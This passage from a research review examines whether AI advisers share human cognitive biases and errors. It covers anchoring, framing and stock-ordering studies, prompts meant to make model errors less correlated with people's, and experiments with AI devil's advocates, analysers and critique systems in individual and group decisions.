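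One of the insider-trading cases shows how this can happen. The agent bought shares after a tip and told its manager that it had considered the tip, so the correct answer was that the report was not deceptive. All three unaided raters got this right. All three who saw Sonnet's candidates called the report deceptive, and they were less confident than the unaided raters.

These comparisons are observational, since Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and may not have assigned raters at random. The advice also differed from the answers used to score the models, because the scored models could search the web on two of the datasets and the versions that advised raters could not. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points, and some of that loss probably came from the advice being worse than the scored answers.

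An early version of the team's software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers on the cultural questions because of their formatting, but almost none from raters who worked through subtasks. This error produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset until the team fixed it. Where the models were wrong, accuracy fell by a large and similar amount for both methods, so a similar error is unlikely to explain the fall, but only a randomised experiment could show how much of it the advice caused.

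Choosing between the human and the model answer for each question did not recover much of the lost potential. Shi and colleagues tried rules that made this choice based on confidence, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even using the rule that did best on the test questions in each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure for agreement among the raters was 64%.

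### Which human biases models share

Case-by-case data like these are rare. Far more studies use paired prompts to check whether a model has a known human bias. These studies can show that people and models share a bias, which makes shared errors likely, but most do not record whether both get the same questions wrong.

Anchoring is the bias that recent models most clearly share with people, at least when they have to estimate something they can't recall. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 management decisions that tested six biases. Each decision came in a neutral version and a manipulated one, for example with an irrelevant number added. Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's, and the effect was strong. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably reduce it. Telling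 them to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced it on all five anchoring questions, though with so few questions the result fell just short of statistical significance.

Other results on anchoring depend on the task. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found almost no anchoring when models estimated the number of African countries, because they recalled that there are 54. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) summarises conflicting findings. Some researchers found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while others found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to ignore the anchor. An AI adviser is therefore most likely to share a person's anchoring on judgement calls, such as budgets or timelines, where neither has a known answer to recall.

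On several other biases, models often err in the opposite direction to people. In Kraishan's tests, all seven models tended to reverse the human pattern on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what has already gone into it). With five questions per bias, only the reversal on framing was statistically reliable. In the digital-twins study, five of six models showed a similar reversal on sunk costs. A model with a reversed bias is still responding to something irrelevant, so it isn't more rational than a person. But averaging its answers with a person's would partly cancel their errors, which wouldn't happen with shared anchoring because both err in the same direction.

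Models now make some probability mistakes far less often than people do. One is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The multi-estimate paper cites an experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 did this in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. Another is probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time, the best strategy is to guess red every time, but many people guess red about 70% of the time. All six models in the digital-twins study chose the best strategy, compared with 30% of people. On questions like these, a model can correct a person who is willing to take its advice.

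Older evidence suggested that larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs but more like people in their preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic experiments to four families of models. On questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right and Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, Claude 2 matched the typical human answer on one of six and Claude 3 Opus on four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains the second trend. The reversals Kraishan found on framing and loss aversion in later models do not fit that trend, but the two studies used such different questions that the disagreement may come from the tests.

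Models can also imitate biases that do not affect their own judgement. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models predicted the choices of 1,648 people. Their predictions reproduced the people's framing effect and preference for the status quo, and GPT-4 did this more faithfully than GPT-5. Experiments in which a model answers in the role of a person may therefore measure the model's knowledge of people rather than its own biases.

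### Medical reasoning

The best-known medical study is Wang and Redelmeier (2024), *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, which had GPT-4 answer ten clinical scenarios in the roles of 500 clinicians. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 showed bias in nine of the ten scenarios. When the scenario gave survival rates for lung cancer surgery, 75% of its answers recommended the operation, compared with 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. This gap of 63 points is nearly twice the 34 points found among physicians in earlier research. The exception was base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test. GPT-4 almost never made this mistake, though doctors often do.

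Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show the framing effect, and in some scenarios it was biased in the opposite direction from people. GPT-4 would have reinforced a doctor's framing error, but Gemini would not have. Both models are several generations old.

GPT-4 looked much better on exam questions. According to a summary of the paper, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* rewrote 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam to trigger common clinical biases, and GPT-4 stood out among six models as resistant. The results need not conflict, because exam questions have a single correct answer and the model was not asked to choose a treatment in someone else's role. The evidence for newer models is thinner. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* sorts errors in medical reasoning into types such as anchoring. In one example, a patient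 with epilepsy collapses, and a model fixes on the history and answers "seizure" although the ECG shows complete heart block. A doctor could easily make the same mistake, but classifying the error does not show how often doctors and the model make it on the same patients.

A model can also pick up a bias from the person asking. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, which used simulated patients, models' errors tended to match the patient's mistaken belief. Weaker models performed much worse when the patient was biased, and more advanced models were still vulnerable. A standard exam would not reveal this, because its questions don't include a patient who has already settled on an answer.

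### Ordering stock

In operations research, the newsvendor problem gives an exact measure of bias. A shop must order stock before it knows demand, and unsold units are worthless. To maximise expected profit, it should keep ordering until the chance of selling one more unit falls to the unit's cost divided by its price. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300 and the price is 12, the best order is 225 when each unit costs 3 and 75 when it costs 9. People order too few of the cheap units and too many of the expensive ones.

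*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three models on the newsvendor problem and compared their orders with those people placed in an experiment from 2000.

| | Best order | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost 3 | 225 | 177 | 182 | 176 | 148 |
| Unit cost 9 | 75 | 134 | 175 | 169 | 158 |

All three models had the same bias as people. If a shop averaged a typical person's order with GPT-4's, it would order about 180 of the cheap units, hardly better than the person's 177. It would order about 155 of the expensive ones, worse than the person's 134.

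The bias may have different causes in people and models. A common explanation for the human pattern is that people start from the average demand of 150 and adjust too little. That fits their order of 134, which lies between 150 and the best answer of 75. It can't fully explain the models' behavior, because they ordered more than 150 of the expensive units, moving away from the best answer. According to CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right quantity and then chose a different one, citing risk, even when every possible order was profitable. Supplying the formula for the best order improved the models' results significantly. Chen says he and his colleagues have since found ordering biases in newer models too, though not always for the same reasons.

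## Prompting a model to reason differently from people

Supplying the correct formula improved the models' stock orders, but most decisions have no formula to supply. A simple alternative is to instruct the model, before anyone sees its estimate, to reason in a way that people usually don't. The table gives a simplified example of each main kind of instruction, using the question of whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June.

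| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct the human error | Forecasters say 70%. Decide whether that is too high or too low, and adjust for it. |
| Reason as a contrarian | Give a forecast on the opposite side from most forecasters. |
| Depart from a human rationale | Here is a forecaster's reasoning. Reach a forecast by a different route. |
| Depart from the model's first reasoning | Here is your earlier reasoning. Make a new forecast without using the same points. |
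| Use only some of the information | Make a forecast from the question alone and ignore the background notes. |
| Use the opposite frame | Estimate the chance of a cut and the chance of no cut, then reconcile the two. |

### What the prompts did to error correlation

Byun and Wilder tested the first five kinds. GPT-5 answered 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real forecasting questions. The researchers had 7,383 human forecasts for the same 181 questions. GPT-5-mini predicted the effect sizes in 43 social-science survey experiments, which people had also predicted in earlier research.

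A formula combined the human and model forecasts, and no one in the study read the model's forecasts before making a decision. The formula rescales the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible, then gives the model's forecast only as much weight as Byun and Wilder's cautious rule allows. The rescaled human forecasts alone had a squared error of 0.154 on ForecastBench and 0.00524 on the survey experiments.

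| Data and prompt | Error correlation | Model's squared error | Combined squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ForecastBench** | | | |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 |
| Correct the human error | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.154 |
| Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.153 |
| Depart from a human rationale | 0.985 | 0.453 | 0.154 |
| Depart from own reasoning | 0.966 | 0.461 | 0.154 |
| Use less information | 0.967 | 0.439 | 0.154 |
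| **Survey experiments** | | | |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Correct the human error | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.00520 |
| Contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |
| Depart from own reasoning | 0.213 | 0.0185 | 0.00519 |

Byun and Wilder also tried two more elaborate forms of error correction on both datasets. In one, they told the model to make errors negatively correlated with people's by deliberately forecasting too high where people were probably too low. In the other, the model predicted the human error and then adjusted its own forecast in a separate step. Neither made the correlation negative. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, only contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments produced a negative correlation.

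Even there, the combined error was only 4% lower than with the ordinary prompt, and the model's own squared error rose by 23%. Rescaling the human forecasts, which requires no model, had already halved their squared error from 0.0104 to 0.00524. The other two prompts made GPT-5-mini more accurate without raising the correlation, yet the combined forecast got slightly worse. With only 43 experiments, differences this small may be noise.

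Two prompts in the table showed GPT-5 what people thought, and the correlation on ForecastBench rose under both. GPT-5 may have anchored on the forecasts and reasoning it had to depart from, which would be advice-induced correlation with people influencing the model.

The wording of the error-correction prompt may also have contributed. It defines the human error as the truth minus the human forecast, then asks the model to adjust by double that amount "in the opposite direction". If forecasters say 60% and the truth is 70%, the error is +10 points, and following the prompt literally would lower the forecast when it should go up. The result is therefore weak evidence against error correction in general.

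Telling GPT-5 to ignore the background notes and the criteria for settling each question changed almost nothing. Ignoring shared information makes a model's errors more independent of people's errors only if the model has other relevant information that people lack.

### Problems with the ForecastBench figures

The correlation of 0.963 should not be compared directly with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical between human forecasters. The randomness of yes-or-no outcomes inflates it, so it is comparable only with figures measured in the same way.

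This randomness also limits what any prompt can do. If forecasters give the true probability *p* of each event, the covariance between their errors and the model's is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), whatever the model answers, which is positive unless every outcome is certain in advance. The correlation can become negative only if people and the model are both badly wrong, in opposite directions. Even to bring it to zero on events that are truly 50–50, people would have to say 100% whenever the model said 0%, and the reverse, swapping sides from question to question. A survey experiment's measured effect usually contains much less chance than a single yes-or-no outcome, which may be why the correlation changed sign only for survey experiments.

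A model can also lower the correlation without any new reasoning. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% on half the questions and 20% on the other half, and events happen at those rates. A model that copies the forecaster has an error correlation of 1. A model that swaps the two forecasts has a correlation of 0.55, but it adds no information, and its squared error is 0.52 compared with the forecaster's 0.16. This kind of reversal could largely explain the fall from 0.963 to 0.498, since the contrarian prompt called for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

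The accuracy figures are even stranger. The human forecasters had a squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5 had 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to every question. Asking GPT-5 for unreasonable predictions more than halved its error. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports squared errors of 0.208 to 0.227 for four older models on 100 ForecastBench questions, and notes that groups of experienced forecasters do better than leading models on the benchmark.

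Scoring the forecasts against reversed outcomes would produce this pattern. In the example above, it would give the ordinary forecasts an error of 0.52 and the reversed ones 0.16, close to the 0.514 and 0.216 that Byun and Wilder report for people and the contrarian model. We can't tell from the published figures whether that happened or whether forecasters did unusually badly on these questions. Either way, the figures are poor evidence that contrarian reasoning makes a model a better forecaster. The combined error also barely changed.

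### Why a correction can overshoot

To correct a human error, a model must correctly predict its direction in each case. Suppose a forecaster's estimates are always 10 units off, too high as often as too low. A model takes each estimate and moves it 20 units in the direction it predicts the truth lies. If the direction is right, the model's estimate is 10 units off on the other side, and the average of the two estimates is exactly right. If the direction is wrong, the model's estimate is 30 units off and the average is 20 units off.

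The average therefore has a squared error of 0 when the model picks correctly and 400 when it doesn't, compared with 100 for the forecaster alone. The model has to pick correctly more than 75% of the time for the average to help. At 60%, the expected squared error of the average is 160. A researcher who looked only at the error correlation would still count this as a success, because the correlation has fallen to 0.29, from 1 for a model that copied the forecaster. With 60% accuracy about the direction, the best policy is to move the joint estimate by only 2 units, which lowers its expected squared error from 100 to 96.

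A general description of human bias won't show which way people err in a particular case. In the newsvendor problem, people order too many expensive units, so a model that had learned only that "people order too little" would push those orders even higher. The relation between human and model errors also varies by topic. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining human and model predictions on some topics and applied it to others. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, its squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted on immigration itself. For experiments on agenda setting (how media coverage affects which issues people consider important), the two formulas did equally well.

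Prompts that ask for deliberate errors can also mislead people. Averaging a forecast that is intentionally too high with one that is too low can give a more accurate result, but someone who saw only the high forecast could mistake it for the model's honest estimate.

### Warning the model about a bias

A prompt can also warn a model about a bias it shares with people. Bini and colleagues tried this on three questions from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Telling models to act as rational investors helped a little, but giving them a four-step procedure for choosing rationally did not. When the prompt included the main findings of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29% and humanlike answers rose by about 20%. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The models may instead have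 treated a description of how people choose as a guide to how to answer.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that telling a model to be a rational investor did not correct extrapolation bias, the tendency to assume that recent trends will continue. A more specific warning, which defined the bias and told the model to avoid it, reduced the bias but did not remove it. Kraishan's instruction to restate the numbers in a question made one of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3, more anchored.

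All three studies measured the model's own bias. A smaller bias in the model would reduce shared error if people had the same bias on the same cases, but none of them tested that.

### Asking for reasons against the first answer

Psychologists have long advised people to consider how they might be wrong, and it is easy to give a model similar instructions. Schoenegger and colleagues included several among the 38 prompts in their forecasting study. In one, they told the model to give pros and cons. In another, a premortem, they told it to imagine that the event had happened, then that it hadn't, and to explain each result. Other prompts called for counterfactual reasoning or a simulated debate.

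In the main analysis, these four prompts lowered squared error by between 0.003 and 0.009, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Two other prompts clearly raised the error, by 0.030 when the model was asked for Bayesian reasoning and by 0.033 when it had to propose, evaluate and select an answer. A warning about anchoring moved forecasts closer to 50%, from an average of 13.4 points away to 11.9, without improving accuracy.

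In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably improved the forecasts. All of these models date from 2024. The studies measured accuracy, not correlation with human errors, so a prompt could have made the models' errors more independent of people's without anyone noticing.

Looking for opposing evidence worked better when the model could test its ideas. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic experiment on confirmation bias. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule and proposes another three numbers to test. It then learns whether they fit, and has up to 45 turns to find the rule. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the guess is "even numbers going up by two", testing 8, 10, 12 can't show that the guess is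 wrong, because those numbers fit both. People often choose tests like this, and so did the models.

One prompt told the model to reverse some property of its previous test. Another, also developed for people, asked it to look for two complementary rules at once. Among six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first prompt and 57% with the second. Among five that answered directly, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first and fell to 13% with the second.

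Feedback probably explains much of the difference from forecasting. A model that runs an unhelpful test loses a turn, while a forecaster that reasons its way to a wrong answer gets no correction before the decision. Contrarian prompts may therefore be more useful for deciding what to check than for drawing conclusions. Jhaveri and colleagues measured both the bias and whether the models found the correct rule, but did not compare the models' mistakes with people's mistakes on the same rules.

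### Putting the question both ways

An opposite-frame prompt does not require the model to know which way people err. If a treatment has a 60% chance of success, anyone can work out that it has a 40% chance of failure and include that figure.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' advice depends on whether they are given the chance of success or the chance of failure. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to a proposed action in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Switching from the chance of success to the chance of failure changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The models rarely went from "yes" to "no", and more often went from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain".

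The researchers then tried two remedies with three of the models on 32 scenarios. Without a remedy, the frame changed 34.2% of answers. Stating both probabilities in the question cut this to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. Instructing the model to work out both probabilities and not to rely on the wording was less effective, cutting the rate only to 22.8%.

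Some models may not need this prompting for simpler choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were insensitive to whether the choices were framed as gains or losses, while conversational models were more sensitive to this framing than people were. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer in about a third of the scenarios in the main test by Zhang and colleagues. A model can calculate a gamble's average payoff, but advice about a treatment or a job also depends on preferences that the scenario may not state.

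Giving a model more detail about the options can also weaken framing effects, but not reliably. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let models read up to four cards about a safe and a risky option. One card described outcomes as things saved and another described them as things lost, so a model that opened both saw both frames. With no cards, loss wording reduced safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. With four cards, this gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the cards' content favoured the safe option, which may explain some of the narrowing.

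All three framing studies measured whether the wording changed a model's choice. Ge and colleagues also compared models' choices with people's and found a correlation of at most 0.42 for the leading models, but this figure doesn't measure whether their errors are correlated. Zhang and colleagues note that most of their scenarios have no defined correct answer, so a model could give the same bad advice under both wordings.

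The lung cancer example shows the likely benefit to a joint decision most clearly. Physicians and GPT-4 both favoured surgery more when they saw survival rates rather than mortality rates. Giving the model both rates could remove its bias without changing the doctor's, so the two would no longer be wrong for the same reason. The doctor would still have to listen when the model disagreed, and none of the three studies had people make decisions with the model's advice.

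## Advice that argues against the person or the group

The prompts in the previous section changed how a model reasoned. Designers can also have the model argue against whatever people currently think. A counterargument may bring out evidence that a person has not weighed. In a group, it may support a member who privately disagrees with the others. It may also slow people down before they accept the first plausible answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10.

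The same paper suggests that counterarguments might fail because of confirmation bias. People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, so they may discount advice that contradicts them. Using an ordinary assistant may strengthen this bias. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Batista and Griffiths that found signs of this in the three-number task, which Jhaveri and colleagues adapted for models. However, that paper's own evidence on flattering AI was more reassuring.

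### The cost of always disagreeing

Suppose a person is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers, and a devil's advocate always argues for the other answer. The advocate then argues for the wrong answer 70% of the time. Over 100 questions, a person who switches on a fifth of their 70 correct answers loses 14. To break even, they must also switch on 14 of their 30 wrong answers, or 47%. The advocate improves this person's accuracy only if they are more than 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to switch when wrong as when right. For someone who is right 90% of the time, they must be more than 9 times as likely.

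An advocate that always takes the side opposite the person's has an error correlation with them of −1, the lowest possible. But its choice of side adds no information, just as reversing a forecaster's predictions adds none. The advocate can help only if its arguments are more convincing when they are true. A more eloquent advocate is not necessarily better, since it will also talk people out of more correct answers.

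The earlier example of 100 cases, with independent errors, shows what an advocate can do that ordinary advice cannot.

| | Cases | An ordinary adviser supports | A devil's advocate supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both person and model right | 56 | the right answer | the wrong answer |
| Only the person right | 14 | the wrong answer | the wrong answer |
| Only the model right | 24 | the right answer | the right answer |
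| Both wrong | 6 | the wrong answer | the right answer |

The advocate does better than the ordinary adviser only on the 6 cases that the person and the model both get wrong, where ordinary advice would confirm the person's mistake. To challenge those 6 answers, it also has to argue against 56 correct answers that the person and the model share. If shared errors are more common, the advocate challenges 13 shared errors and 63 shared correct answers, which is a better ratio but still a poor one. If it spoke only when the model disagreed with the person, it would behave like an ordinary adviser and miss every shared error.

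### Assigned and sincere dissent

In *Considering the Opposite*, published in 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a way of getting people to argue with themselves. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing, and asking them to be fair and unbiased did not prevent this. They were less biased when asked to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed the other way. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave similar results. Both experiments measured how even-handed people were, and neither had a correct answer to compare their judgments with.

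The evidence on decision quality comes mainly from management research. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice that nobody challenged. He found no such clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan and an alternative built on opposite assumptions.

In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissent led group members to produce more and better solutions than any of three versions of role-played dissent, even when the group knew that the advocate really held the view. They measured the quantity and quality of solutions, so the experiment does not show how much either kind of dissent improves accuracy.

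A model told to oppose a group is much closer to the assigned advocate, because it would argue the other side if the group changed its mind. When a model gives its own answer, and that answer differs from the person's, the disagreement is closer to sincere dissent and more informative. The model disagrees in 38 of the 100 cases above and is right in 24 of those 38. A listener should therefore give some weight to the fact that an ordinary adviser disagrees, but should judge a devil's advocate only on its arguments.

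Using a model as devil's advocate avoids one drawback of using a person, who may worry about losing the group's acceptance. However, groups won't necessarily take the model's objections seriously.

### Attacking the AI or attacking the majority

When a group already has an AI's recommendation, a devil's advocate can oppose either the recommendation or the group. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested both with 350 people in 120 groups, which started with three members each. The groups predicted whether each of eight defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted. In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction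 or the majority's first opinion, and either posted three short critiques at the start or replied to members throughout.

Of the four versions of the advocate, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. Groups with this advocate outperformed groups without one by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). That is at most about 7 percentage points, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score can't exceed 50 points. The result only just reached significance and could easily be chance, since all four versions were compared against the same control group. Neither version that opposed the majority had a significant effect.

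The researchers had also deliberately trained RiskComp on biased data, and it was right on only about 56% of the cases they used. An advocate that opposed it was arguing for the right answer about 44% of the time. If the model had been right on 90% of cases, the same advocate would have been right only 10% of the time. Opposing the majority may have failed partly because the groups' first opinions were more accurate than RiskComp's, so an advocate that opposed them was wrong more often. Chiang and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that GPT-3.5's arguments were too weak to persuade a majority, or that its criticism made members less confident and less willing to talk.

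The study measured shared error indirectly. There were only two possible answers, so any group that followed a wrong recommendation made the same mistake as RiskComp. None of the four advocates significantly changed how often groups followed wrong recommendations. The gain in accuracy came mainly from defendants similar to those in RiskComp's training data, although the largest benefit might have been expected on the unfamiliar ones, where RiskComp was right only 37.5% of the time.

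Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest of all five conditions, and scored the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. These groups also had longer discussions. Some participants said the advocate asked interesting questions, but others mocked or ignored it when it repeated itself. Asking people how well a discussion went would therefore be a poor way to choose between these designs.

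### Arguments for and against every answer

An adviser can also set out the evidence on each side without opposing anyone. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, compared such an adviser, which they call an analyser, with a devil's advocate and an ordinary recommender. 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, saw the AI's help and then gave a final answer. The recommender gave its answer and highlighted the words that had influenced it. The analyser showed which words counted for and against each category and marked two likely categories. The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the person's choice, and suggested another category even when the underlying model agreed with the person. In a pilot, people got about 80% of the items right, so the devil's advocate was usually arguing against a correct answer.

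When the model was right on 90% of items, the recommender led to significantly more accurate final answers than the analyser or the devil's advocate. When the model was right on 65%, the analyser led to the most accurate answers, but its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate.

Ma and colleagues counted a wrong final answer as overreliance if the model also got the item wrong, so their measure is a rate of joint error. With the weaker model, this rate was lower for the devil's advocate than for the recommender. But the advocate also led people to make more mistakes on items that the model got right. Both changes lower the error correlation between person and model, but only the first improves accuracy.

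The most relevant cases are those in which the person's first answer and the model's answer were both wrong. With the weaker model, people given the analyser or the devil's advocate recovered from these shared errors more often than people given the recommender. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because this subset had too few cases. The results for the stronger model are even less certain, because it was wrong on only 2 of the 20 items.

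Participants were reluctant to use the devil's advocate again, whichever model it used. With the weaker model, they were most satisfied with the analyser. The news task was easy and had little at stake. *Beyond the Recommender* (Liu, Manson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison for complex managerial decisions.

### Checking answers from a model that is usually right

Showing both sides might also help people check a model's answers on subjects they know little about. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. All could talk to an OpenAI model from 2023, which the researchers told them was correct most of the time but not always. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

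In the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, the model alone scored 75%. People who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly less than if they had copied its answers. People who first read both sets of arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. Reading the arguments made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, and because each question had two possible answers, this means they shared fewer of its errors. But they were not clearly more accurate overall than people who only talked to the model.

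Showing people only one side of an argument can make their judgments less accurate. Recchia and colleagues summarise an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and their accuracy fell as a result. AI devil's advocates carry the same risk, because better language models will also be more persuasive when their assigned side is wrong.

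In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw the model's answer with its reasoning and could check it online for as long as they liked. The model also gave half of them questions meant to guide their research, but these gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias is a plausible cause, because people who have read an answer may look for evidence that supports it. Wrong answers on specialist subjects may also be hard for an outsider to refute.

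Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Hard questions probably prompted longer conversations, so the messages may not have caused the errors. But the pattern suggests that people answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest. This produces complementarity without anyone spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question that the person can.

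### The same facts in two frames

Some advice can counter a bias without taking a side. For example, an adviser can give a doctor both the survival rate and the death rate for an operation without knowing whether the doctor favors surgery. This avoids the main drawback of a devil's advocate, which is that a doctor who was already right has to resist a new argument.

Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy only on models. To show that doctors or patients decide better after seeing both figures from an AI, researchers would need to use decisions with known best answers and compare people who received one frame, the other, or both. None of the AI experiments in this section did this.

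Even if the method works, it can correct only biases that come from how someone describes the facts. Showing a budget both as a cost and as a saving will not correct an estimate that the person and the model have both anchored on last year's figure. The method also adds no information, so it can't help when both rely on the same faulty test result.

### Criticising a person's own reasoning

A devil's advocate attacks a conclusion, but people may be more willing to reconsider their reasons for it. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that challenges those reasons. People classified house prices as low, medium or high, chose which facts about the house supported their answer, and said how confident they were. A statistical model then checked their reasons for gaps and weaknesses.

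For example, if someone classified a house as expensive because of its size, the system might ask how their confidence would change if they also considered the kitchen. It would then show how much the kitchen changed the model's confidence in the person's answer, and what the sales data suggested. It could also ask about facts that seemed to weaken the person's case, or about a different price band that the evidence might support, but it never showed the model's prediction.

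The 402 participants had this critique system, a recommender, an analyser or no AI. The AI was right on 8 of the 10 houses for which people had help. The recommender and the analyser improved accuracy compared with no AI. Accuracy with the critique system did not differ significantly from accuracy in any other condition.

The critique system made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people using the critique system gave its wrong answer 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people using the recommender. But when the AI was right, they failed to reach its answer 28% of the time, compared with 20% with the recommender.

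Because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, critique would cause people to miss about 6.3 correct answers per 100 houses while preventing about 2.5 shared errors. Even if every prevented error became a correct answer, people would get nearly 4 fewer houses right than with the recommender. The actual difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour could have produced a small gain.

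Overreliance fell mainly among people who knew something about the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. Criticism of someone's reasons may only be useful if that person knows enough to judge it. People found the critique system more mentally demanding than the recommender, and 75 of the 102 users who gave a usable answer said they would rather have had a direct recommendation. Those who preferred the critique mentioned having more control and thinking for themselves. Others said that it gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves. Tian and colleagues found that the critiques had no significant effect on how well people judged houses afterwards without help.

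### Groups with unequal power

People in a junior position may keep quiet when they disagree. An AI that raises objections might make disagreement seem more normal or express the junior person's objection for them. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who believed the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a more ambitious one.

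Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to GPT-4o, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
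|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling free to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

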